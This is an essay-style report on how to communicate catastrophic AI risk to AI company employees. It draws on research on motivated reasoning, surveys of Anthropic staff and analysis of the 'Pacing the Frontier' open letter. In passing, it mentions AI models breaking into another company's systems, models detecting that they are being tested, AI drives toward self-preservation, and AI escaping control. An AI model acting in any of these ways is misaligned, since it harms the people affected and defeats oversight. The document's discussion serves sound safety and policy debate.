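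A trusted peer might help in either case, so the peer's success wouldn't show which explanation was right. Unlike most voters, engineers can run the test themselves. If the second engineer's only objection is to the safety group, reproducing the group's result on her own computer should change her mind. If she then finds a series of new faults in the test, she may be rejecting the result to protect something else.

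### Pride in the job

Most of this research is about political parties, which differ from professions. An engineer's colleagues hear her opinions at lunch and may one day decide whether to hire her, while most of the millions of people in a voter's party will never learn what that voter thinks. But the engineer also knows more about the hazard than a voter does, and her beliefs can affect it. Kahan argues that ordinary citizens lose nothing by being wrong. That argument doesn't apply to a refinery operator who misjudges the pressure in a tank, and it applies less to an engineer who helps decide whether a model is safe to release.

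The sociologist Parker Muzzerall interviewed about 18 oil and gas workers in Fort McMurray, the centre of Canada's oil sands industry, in a project that began in 2021. They included plant operators, site nurses and sales managers. He told the journalist Markham Hislop on the podcast *Energi Talks* that they saw the move away from oil as a threat to their community and way of life as well as their income. They felt they supplied something the world needed, which for a long time had been true. Political leaders told them that oil had a secure future, and they repeated this to one another in break rooms and at the curling rink.

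Many oil workers told Muzzerall that they would accept the decline of oil if the market caused it, but they objected to environmentalists, liberals and the federal government shutting the industry down on moral grounds. A worker loses the same wage in both cases, so something besides money must explain the different reactions. Being told that your product is too expensive is unpleasant, but it doesn't imply that you are a bad person for having produced it.

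This explanation has some problems. The workers also doubted that renewable energy could meet the world's demand, so they could say they would accept the market's verdict without expecting it to go against them. Their answers might also reflect *solution aversion*, which means doubting a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy. And about 80% of Fort McMurray votes Conservative, so the effect of the job is hard to separate from the effect of the party. With eighteen interviews and no comparison group, the study can't resolve these problems.

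The workers' loyalty to people they knew is easier to see. About half of them had already heard of a *just transition*, meaning pay, retraining and investment for workers and places harmed by a policy. Everyone who had heard of it compared it with the closure of Alberta's coal industry, and some had friends and relatives in coal towns who had told them there was nothing just about it. Those accounts are a sensible reason to distrust promises of a just transition, whether or not that distrust also supports the workers' identity.

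Muzzerall suggested separating the practical case for moving away from oil from the moral one. That is harder with AI, because one can argue for solar panels on cost alone, but a warning about human extinction is a moral claim however politely it is made. The speaker can still avoid also accusing listeners of being wrong to work in AI, since an engineer can consider whether her company's next model is dangerous without first agreeing that she should not have taken the job.

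### Reassuring people first

*Self-affirmation* is an exercise meant to make bad news less threatening. Before hearing the news, people spend a few minutes writing about a value that matters to them, such as friendship, usually one unrelated to the topic. In theory, this reminder of what is good in their lives leaves them less need to resist the message. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum applying this idea to superintelligence, or AI that outperforms humans. Baum says some people may reject warnings about it because they find it hard to feel capable if computers will soon surpass them.

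The evidence for self-affirmation is better in health than in politics. A 2015 meta-analysis of health experiments by Tracy Epton and colleagues found that it made people slightly more willing to accept unwelcome messages and had a somewhat larger effect on their behaviour. In 2022, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues published a set of political experiments in which separate research teams had used different versions of the exercise. It had little effect on policy attitudes, factual beliefs, belief in conspiracy theories or hostility between parties.

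Warnings about AI are probably closer to the political case. A smoker who accepts a health warning can quit and feel better about herself, but an engineer who accepts a warning about AI may have to think worse of the last ten years of her career. A few minutes of writing about friendship seems unlikely to make up for that, and she might find the exercise patronising. A speaker with an hour should probably skip the exercise.

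### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observes that online argument about AI risk has begun to turn tribal, with people calling each other "doomer" (someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe) or "accelerationist" (someone who wants to develop AI as fast as possible). Yampolskiy collected a long list of insults that sceptics had used against people who worry about AI, including "luddite", "fearmongers" and "AI weenies". He also calls some sceptics "AI Risk Deniers" and compares them to climate change deniers, though he describes sceptics in general as very smart and ethical.

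Labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" can turn a factual claim into a sign of group membership. An employee might think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and want outside inspections but no pause. If her colleagues hear any mention of extinction as doomer talk, they may assume she wants to shut the company down. She can either correct them every time or stop mentioning the risk. A speaker who calls the audience accelerationists creates the same problem by giving people who had never thought of themselves as a group a position to defend.

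It is less clear how far this has gone among people who work in AI. Field emailed 1,090 of them and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. Their opinions formed two clusters, in which AI is either a tool that people can control or an agent that they can't. These clusters don't necessarily reflect group identity, because anyone who thinks that AI systems will have no goals of their own will naturally also think that people can switch them off. More than three-quarters of respondents also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which would be surprising if concern had become a sign of belonging to one group.

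The least concerned respondents also knew least about AI safety. Only 21% of the whole sample knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Some people may avoid the subject because they find it threatening, but others may have been busy with other work, and people who were already worried had more reason to read about it. For those who were busy, explaining the concept may work better than focusing on their psychology.

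Once a position has become a sign of group identity, even a disaster may not settle the argument. One study that Bayes and colleagues cite found that a hurricane in North Carolina brought the Republicans it had hit closer to Democrats on climate change, on average, but the most politically engaged and partisan Republicans became more sceptical. A serious AI accident could likewise fail to convince everyone in the field, and could make some people more sceptical of the risk.

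### Working for a company founded on safety

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, according to Nolan. Its founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and most of the early employees came from the AI safety community. When Anthropic listed on the stock market, its president, Daniela Amodei, said its "safety-first" culture was much of what set it apart from other technology companies.

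This paragraph is an inference from research on groups other than Anthropic's staff. At a company like Anthropic, believing in the risk is probably part of belonging. A refinery worker may lose standing by worrying aloud about the climate, but an Anthropic researcher who says that AI could kill everyone is repeating something her employer tells investors. The claim that Anthropic itself makes a catastrophe more likely is more threatening to her, because it would mean she has been contributing to what she joined the company to prevent. Identity-protective cognition would lead her to accept a high estimate of the risk but look much harder for flaws in any criticism of her employer. A speaker could easily mistake her agreement that the risk is high for progress in persuading her that Anthropic adds to it.

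She may also have good reasons to trust the company. She sees more of its safety work than outsiders do, and people who distrusted it were less likely to apply. The shared identity may also be weakening. Former staff told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, and someone who joined the sales team last spring may see working there as just a good job.

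Some Anthropic employees have friends in the wider AI safety community, parts of which have turned against the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An employee who hears this from old friends will disappoint somebody whichever side she takes. The criticism might make her reconsider or defend her colleagues more strongly.

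An experiment could test whether a safety-based identity makes Anthropic's staff more lenient towards their own company. Researchers would give staff at several AI companies the same account of a safety failure, naming the reader's own employer in half of the copies and a rival in the other half. If Anthropic's staff judged their own company more leniently than a rival, and the gap was wider than at other companies, their safety-based identity would be a likely reason.

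## Finding out what AI builders already believe, and why

An engineer who seems unmoved by a warning about AI may never have heard the argument behind it, or she may have accepted it years ago and decided to keep working on AI. Explaining the argument would help in the first case but bore her in the second, so a speaker should ask what she thinks before explaining it.

A speaker at an AI company is likely to meet five kinds of listener.

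| Listener | A question to ask | Likely answer | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not met the arguments | How do people who worry about this think it would happen? | Something vague, or the plot of a film | Explain the mechanism with technical examples |
| Knows the arguments and disagrees | Which step seems weakest to you? | A particular step, with a reason | Discuss the evidence on that step |
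| Agrees but stays silent | Do your colleagues know you think this? | No, or only close friends | Help her find out how many colleagues agree |
| Agrees and thinks working inside helps | What would be worse if someone else had your job? | A definite contribution | Examine that contribution, and ask what would make her leave |
| Agrees but sees no use in acting alone | Would you support a limit that bound every company? | Yes, if rivals really had to obey it | Discuss what she could do together with others |

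The order of the questions matters, because someone who can't describe the argument can't yet say whether she agrees with it. A speaker would learn much less by asking only for her p(doom), the probability she assigns to an AI catastrophe. Two engineers may both say 10%, even though one hides her worry from her team and the other thinks her job is to reduce the risk.

These conversations work best in private, because a worried employee may sound just like a sceptic when a manager is in the room. Some people fit two descriptions, such as an engineer who keeps quiet because she thinks speaking up would change nothing.

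The reason a listener gives for building AI may not be her real one. A speaker can test it by asking her to imagine that one circumstance has changed. If she says she builds powerful models only because rivals would build them anyway, he can ask whether she would still want to build them if a treaty stopped the rivals. If she would, the rivals weren't her main reason.

### People who have not met the arguments

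Expert opinion in Field's survey on AI fell into two clusters, which differed on whether people can control AI. Respondents who saw AI as a tool also tended to think warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated, and they wanted highly capable AI sooner. Those who saw it as an agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

The most quotable result is that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the paper's main table). But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a danger can deserve research even if newspapers exaggerate it. A speaker who cites the 78% as evidence that most experts expect a catastrophe is misusing it.

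Low concern was linked to unfamiliarity with AI safety. Among respondents who were very familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, explaining the research well might change a lot of minds.

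The evidence for that is thin. The 15% represents only three or four people. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Judging by the published percentages, about 14 respondents worked in industry and about eight in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. They knew the vocabulary and were worried, so including them strengthens the correlation even if learning the vocabulary never changed anyone's mind.

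The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did, so a sceptic could argue that their worry, too, comes from ignorance.

Field ran a small experiment to test whether reading warnings makes people more concerned. Respondents were randomly assigned one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Afterwards people were very slightly more concerned, but the change could easily have been chance. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of what months of study might do. A better experiment would offer a course on AI safety to volunteers,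 admit half of them at random, and survey everyone a year later.

Some readers had specific objections to the passages. One complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, which they said nobody with "a scientific brain" would do. Someone with that objection has already seen the argument, so instead of another introduction they need a better reason to trust the trend.

Older surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, reached thousands of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. Field reports that roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress above 10%, and that the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061. Worry was therefore already common among researchers when the surveys came out, in 2024 or earlier, but neither figure is a good guide to what AI builders think in late 2026. Field warned in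 2025 that results only a few years old might no longer hold.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

In Field's survey, 42% thought AI that could outdo the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. Few people at Anthropic would say that now. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic staff and American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026.

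| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers' hours |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

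The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026) reports that Anthropic polled 1,334 people from all its departments, about a quarter of the company. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know" on each question, and the analysis excluded those answers. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When Morning Consult asked a new sample in September, the public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. These differences don't come close to explaining the gap of about 50 points between staff and the public.

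Staff might expect more of AI because they own shares in the company, or because people who expect fast progress are more likely to apply. But they also see more of what AI can do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Someone who checks these agents' output all day has better reason than most people to expect more of them.

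Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was very similar in each. Park reports that they interpret this to mean that the two groups have had different experiences of AI but don't hold different theories of the labour market. Anthropic's staff evidently don't assume that everyone's jobs are safe from their product, which is some evidence against the idea that they deny every harm it might do. However, someone with $10 million in shares can fairly easily admit that AI may cause unemployment.

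The survey covered capabilities and the economy but not catastrophe. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may be looking forward to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. A speaker at Anthropic can therefore skip arguing that AI will soon be powerful and ask staff what they think will keep a very powerful system under control.

### People who know the arguments and disagree

Some people understand the case for catastrophic risk well and reject part of it. In *AI as normal technology*, published by Knight Columbia in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, meaning a society better able to withstand whatever goes wrong. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse.

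An engineer might expect AI to keep improving quickly, perhaps even through recursive self-improvement, and still think that people and organisations will adopt it slowly enough to leave time to deal with problems as they appear. Showing her another impressive benchmark result would not address her view, because she already expects rapid progress.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the forecasting group AI Futures Project to Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict speed limits on progress, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. A speaker and a sceptical engineer can work through a list like this to find the claim they disagree on.

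That claim can then be checked against evidence. For instance, the agents that Wilmers and colleagues describe spread through Anthropic very quickly, which is evidence against slow adoption. But Anthropic builds the agents and has strong reasons to use them, so a hospital or a tax office might take many years longer. The example should therefore weaken the view of someone who thought no organisation could change that fast, but hardly affect someone who was already thinking about hospitals.

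A speaker can ask an engineer in advance what result would change her mind, to tell a reasoned objection from an excuse. He should answer the same question himself, because he can't fairly criticize her for holding to her estimate if no result could lower his own. An engineer who puts the risk at 2% and a speaker who puts it at 20% might both think outside testing is worth the cost, so they may not need to agree on the size of the risk.

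### People who agree but say nothing

A listener who stays silent about AI risk, or does not sign a public statement about it, may still take the risk seriously. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, had not signed. In the discussion under his essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained that he supported the right kind of global ban but wanted to think more about requiring public support.

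Staff also have ordinary reasons for saying little in public. Carlsmith mentions confidential information, informal social pressure, lack of time, and the extra scrutiny people give to anything an AI company employee says.

People who worry about AI risk can stay silent because their colleagues do. Suppose six of the ten people on a team are worried and none of them mentions it. Each of the six sees nine colleagues who seem calm, and may conclude that she is the only one worried. An anonymous poll would help if everyone saw the results, whereas more evidence about AI wouldn't, because the six already believe in the risk. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees about the economy in four days, so it could ask about catastrophe just as quickly. It would be better for an outside organisation to run the poll, because employees may not trust their employer to keep their answers anonymous.

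### Why people who agree stay

Carlsmith thinks that technology like Anthropic's has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will play an important role in that, and that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He took a job there anyway, helping to design the character of its Claude models, so telling him that AI is dangerous would not change his mind about working there.

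Carlsmith argues in part that it's better to have a relatively careful company among the leaders, because it can show others how to test for danger, publish evidence that people will believe, and support regulation. A spokesperson for Anthropic described this to Nolan as "a race to the top on safety". Critics reply that another leading company also speeds up the race. Carlsmith accepts this drawback but thinks the benefits outweigh it, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

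Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic. If the company lowers it by 4 points by setting a good example and raises it by 2 by speeding up the race, the chance is 18% and the world is safer with Anthropic. If speeding up the race adds 6 points instead, the chance is 22% and the world would be safer without the company. Nobody has measured either effect. Anthropic could be more careful than its rivals in both cases, so showing that it is more careful doesn't prove that it makes the world safer.

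Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that a company can be the best option and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic looks good to people who believe that competence and care can solve the safety problems, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. So a speaker might learn more by asking an engineer how hard she thinks those problems are than by asking whether she trusts her employer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after concluding that it was reckless to keep developing advanced AI.

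Another reason for staying is influence. Carlsmith argues that his own work could do good even if Anthropic as a whole does harm, and he thinks the same of safety researchers there such as Evan Hubinger. This argument is much weaker for someone who sells subscriptions. She could give part of her salary away, but otherwise her job does good only if the company does.

Critics think people who want to restrain AI companies should work outside them, because the companies have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith answers that a pause would mainly give people time to learn how to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that research. He concedes that Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who care about safety, and that working there could change his views or limit what he says. Before joining, he and the company agreed that he could write freely about AI and would need its approval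 only to write about his own work there. If he can't do the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

His commitment is useful because he made it in advance. A speaker can ask any employee who believes in working from the inside to write down what would make her leave. If she can't think of anything, she may be staying for some other reason. If something she wrote down happens and she stays, she will at least know that she changed her standard.

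The argument that rivals would keep building AI anyway appeals both to people who value their influence and to people who think they have none. Commenters on Carlsmith's essay quoted Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee speaking only for himself, on when he would stop building. He said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In a less certain case, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve, because other companies and governments might take it as a serious warning or might laugh and carry on. Someone who thinks this way needs evidence about how others would react more than further evidence of danger.

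In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "inevitable", but objects to the belief that doom is inevitable, partly because it is self-fulfilling. Belief in an unstoppable race can be self-fulfilling too. If each of four companies continues only because it expects the other three to continue, each is right about the others, yet all four could stop together. But if one would continue regardless, the other three face a real problem, which an agreement among themselves would not solve.

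### How careful people can make a careless company

A company can take risks that most of its employees would not choose, partly because of which employees stay. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 engineers put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other 80 put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. If the worried 20 resign and the company replaces them with people who think like the 80, the average falls to 5% even though nobody has changed their mind. The company now looks more confident, and new recruits may take that as evidence that the work is safe.

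The people who remain may each behave reasonably given what they know. One team finds a worrying test result, another knows that the fix failed, and a third sets the release date. Unless somebody puts these facts together, no one sees a good reason to object. An engineer who sees the reason may expect that if she objects, the company will replace her on the project with someone less careful. So she stays and tries to make the release slightly safer. Nine colleagues do the same, though they would all have refused if they had known about one another.

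Financial incentives have the same effect. Suppose a board can release a model now, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, or wait, with a 5% chance that the company goes bankrupt. Shareholders would lose their whole investment, and no more, in either a catastrophe or a bankruptcy, so releasing now is the better choice if the board considers only the shares. The directors may care a great deal about humanity, but to act on that concern they have to overrule the financial argument every time it comes up.

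This can also happen across an industry. Staff at five companies may all work hard because each group thinks its own company would use powerful AI most responsibly, even though at least four of the groups are wrong.

A speaker who understands this doesn't need to accuse anyone of bad faith. He can ask an engineer which people at her company see all the test results, and what happens when two people object to the same release. She may not know, and finding out would do more good than asking herself whether she is doing something wrong.

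### "Your salary makes you say that"

A plumber who says your pipe is leaking will earn money if you believe him. That is a good reason to check the pipe, but it isn't evidence that the pipe is dry. Similarly, if an engineer says a safety test is misleading because the model could detect that it was being tested, anyone with access can check her claim, whatever she earns. Her pay matters more if she says only that she has seen reassuring results she can't share, because her listeners then have to rely on her judgment.

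The accusation also fits almost anything she might say. Critics can say an executive is protecting the share price if he calls AI safe, and advertising how powerful his product is if he says it could kill everyone. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay calls the second charge very common. Self-interest explains both statements equally well, so it can't help anyone decide which is true. People who warn about AI for a living also have salaries, donors and reputations to protect.

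Pay can still bias people. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee said they had never noticed their shares affecting what they argued for inside the company, and thought friends, status and a secure job were much stronger influences. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that affects their choices. The employee could be right about the shares, but introspection is poor evidence. The students in the mock-lawsuit experiments also thought they were immune to bias.

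Changing the incentives makes more sense than arguing about one person's motives. One commenter thought that people who judge whether a model is safe should not own shares in the company that makes it. Carlsmith decided to accept his shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security, and to keep the decision under review. He also thought that if only safety staff were expected to refuse shares, their jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid work. A company could avoid that by paying its safety staff the same total in cash.

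## Choosing a request the audience can afford to accept

Most warnings about AI come with a request, even when the speaker doesn't state it. An engineer who hears that her company's next model could be dangerous may guess that the speaker wants her to resign or the government to shut the company down. If she can't accept that, she has a motive to decide that the model is safe.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

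A man may doubt an X-ray if his dentist wants to pull the tooth, but he probably won't question it if the dentist says a filling will do. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, looked for the same reaction among Republicans and Democrats.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a proposed policy. Some saw a carbon tax or another kind of regulation, while others saw a free-market policy, such as innovation in green technology. Among Republicans, 55% of those who saw the free-market policy thought temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 22% of those who saw regulation. The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers. In another experiment, about violent break-ins, people who favoured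 gun control played down how common break-ins were when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The 33-point gap among Republicans is very imprecise, because each of these experiments had only 120 to 188 participants. Even if the climate experiment had the largest sample and half of it was Republican, only about 47 Republicans would have read each version, and the true gap could plausibly be from 15 to 51 points. A later study co-authored by Graham Dixon of Ohio State University also found that conservatives were more accepting of climate change when they read about free-market solutions. But telling people about solar geoengineering, a remedy that needs no carbon tax, has had small and inconsistent effects.

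Trust could also explain part of the result. A Republican who sees a temperature forecast next to a carbon tax may infer that an environmentalist wrote both, and so discount the forecast. In either case, attaching an unwelcome remedy to a warning makes the warning harder to believe.

The Republicans in the experiment disliked regulation on principle, whereas an AI engineer may dislike a pause because it would cost her money. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on AI staff, though it would be simple. Researchers could give them all the same safety report, ending half the copies with a proposal to halt training and the other half with a proposal for outside testing, and then ask everyone how likely they think a catastrophe is.

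A speaker could discuss the evidence before any remedy, or offer several remedies, some more demanding than others. He shouldn't hide the one he prefers, since an audience that later finds out he wants a ban will trust him less. He also has to ask whether the easier remedy would work. If only a pause would prevent a catastrophe, persuading a company to support outside testing may reassure people without making them safer.

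### Making the loss smaller

A communicator can try to reduce what the audience loses by agreeing, instead of asking for less. The best evidence that this works comes from Spanish coal towns.

Coal mining in Spain had been shrinking for decades when a Socialist government took office in June 2018. The industry survived on state subsidies, and European Union rules required uncompetitive mines that received subsidies to close by the end of that year. After six weeks of talks with unions, mining companies and regional governments, the government reached a deal in October to close 28 mines in Asturias, Teruel and León by the end of 2019. About 1,677 miners and subcontractors would lose their jobs. Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and retraining for green industries. The government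 also promised €250 million to support and invest in the mining areas through 2027, or about €149,000 for each lost job.

Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, compared the change in the Socialist vote in coal-mining municipalities with the change in similar places without mines. In the 2019 election, the change was 1.8 points more favorable to the Socialists in the coal-mining municipalities, a difference the researchers attribute to the agreement. The effect is small, but it is surprising that it was positive, because governments usually lose votes where jobs disappear.

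Bolet and colleagues concluded from interviews and further statistical work that the unions probably made the difference by supporting the agreement and explaining it to people who trusted them. A miner could ask his union representative whether the pension was real. Most AI staff have no union, and a company's managers would be a poor substitute because they also have shares to protect.

The mines were also losing money and likely to close anyway. Miners were choosing between closure with compensation and closure without it, which made the agreement much easier to accept. An AI company that expects years of growth would be giving up far more, and so would its staff. A vote for the Socialists also doesn't show that a miner had come to worry about the climate. He may have accepted the policy because the terms were decent, which is still a useful result for anyone whose main aim is to get the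 policy accepted.

People don't always want compensation to go only to those who lose their jobs. Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley surveyed people in the United States and India for *Creating Climate Coalitions* (2022). In a summary for a political science association, Leah Costik reports considerable support among average voters in both countries for helping the most vulnerable. Bolet and colleagues write that respondents in coal regions preferred spending that benefited the whole community to payments for displaced workers alone, and cite research suggesting that people see community projects as less like a bribe than cash. An engineer offered money to support a pause might also see it as a bribe, particularly if she thinks of herself as someone who can't be bought.

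Alexander Gazmararian is among the researchers who have linked fear for coal jobs to Appalachian support for Donald Trump in 2016. He has also found, in surveys of fossil-fuel communities in the United States, that people there are more willing to support climate policy when it comes with help for those who lose from it. In *Uncertain Futures* (2023), he and Dustin Tingley argue that the main difficulty is credibility. A miner has to give up his job now in return for benefits that a later government could cancel, so he may reasonably turn down an offer that looks generous.

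The oil workers in Fort McMurray had the same worry about a just transition, because friends in Alberta's coal towns had told them how the last one went. However, the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2025) credits Spain's just transition policies with mobilising more than €1 billion and creating over 5,000 jobs in clean industries, though the group promotes these policies and has reason to describe them favourably.

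Adding benefits to a policy can reduce support among people who don't need them. In *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) asked 2,521 American adults about climate policies combined with other measures, including social justice and redistribution programmes that liberals tend to like. The additions either made no difference or reduced support. Other surveys have found that retraining for fossil-fuel workers makes climate policy more popular, so the safest additions are probably those that make up for a loss the policy causes.

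### What AI staff could be offered

An AI engineer who resigns over safety loses her salary and any shares she hasn't yet earned. If the whole industry slows down instead, she may keep her job and all her shares, but the shares will be worth less.

| What she could lose | What might reduce the loss | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned shares, if she resigns over safety | An agreement that some of them still vest after she leaves | The risk that the share price falls |
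| Her job or reputation, if she reports a danger | A confidential channel to an outside body | Colleagues who guess that it was her |
| The right to stay in the country | Legal help, and another employer ready to sponsor her visa | Delay and uncertainty |
| Well-paid, interesting work | Research posts at universities, institutes or public agencies | Lower pay, and less access to the best models |

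Nobody has tested whether any of these measures makes AI staff more willing to accept a warning, speak up or support a slowdown, but some look promising. A foreign engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual American permit for skilled workers, generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor after her job ends. An organisation could remove most of that risk by promising to sponsor her, for a few thousand dollars in fees plus her salary. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic dangers, and researchers could ask staff whether they know about it and would rely on it.

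Compensating staff for a fall in the share price would be much harder. Anthropic's employees held awards worth about $232 billion when the company went public, so covering a 10% fall would cost about $23 billion. No government is likely to pay that to people who are mostly millionaires already, and the public would be right to object. Asking these employees for something that costs them little at first may be more realistic.

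Promises to AI staff would also need to be credible. A clause in a signed contract is more credible than a manager's assurance that nobody will suffer for raising concerns, and an independent trustee could hold the shares so that the company can't break its promise.

### The wording of "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short public statement. Its request required its signers to give up very little.

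Frontier lab employees begin their open letter by writing that AI could make the future dramatically better, "but that outcome is not guaranteed." Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the race to superintelligence, thought this was absurdly mild. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a 90%+ chance, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would close immediately. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes and answers Soares's clause-by-clause critique in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supports the letter but agreed that its opening sentence was the weakest.

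The signers then write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and warn of a "real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control. They do not mention extinction. Soares called the warning solid.

They then write that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and tighten oversight. The word "may" lets people sign if they think the need might never arise, and "option" lets them sign without agreeing to use it. Soares objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because the public could take it to mean break-ins like the one in July, while the signers meant AI systems that outcompete humanity. He also thought that listing security measures made the danger look manageable by ordinary methods, and that such methods would not hold back a machine that was rapidly improving itself. He would have asked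 for an option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control."

Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signers. He supported the ambiguity, which he said was deliberate. He also thought security measures should be included, because people can first agree that they are necessary and later find out that they aren't enough.

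The signers say nobody slows down alone because every company and country faces intense competition, and the tools to slow everyone together don't exist. This is probably true, but it also gives each signer a reason to keep working as before. A company can stop by itself, though, at least for a while. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July break-in had forced his company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

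The signers end by asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools might include ways to check how much computing power a company is using, or a treaty with inspections, but the signers don't specify any. They also don't ask any company to slow down now or say what would justify slowing down later.

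The request is presented as an extension of existing work on monitoring new models. Soares suspected the people making it of pretending to have things under control. Mowshowitz thought they were trying to make the idea easier for the White House to accept by connecting it to a policy the administration already had. He also admired the word "pace", which avoids past arguments over "pause" and "shutdown", but Soares considered it a weasel word.

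### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

The signers included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the public list saved on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signatures. The statement's page later showed 1,171, and Mowshowitz gave 1,224 the day after publication. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

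The researcher Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by 28 July.

| Company | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn counts anyone who lists a company as their employer, which can include contractors and people who forgot to update their profiles after leaving. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, fewer than LinkedIn showed two months earlier. The Google row is less reliable because its staff figure is evidently for Google DeepMind, since Google employs far more than 10,000 people, but the signers include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. Trask also counted signatures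 by searching the page for company names, so he may have counted a few comments by mistake. His totals are slightly higher than akrolsmir's for the same day.

The shares also don't measure how many people agreed with the statement, because some who agreed may not have signed. It had been public for less than a day, many employees may not have seen it, and Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people.

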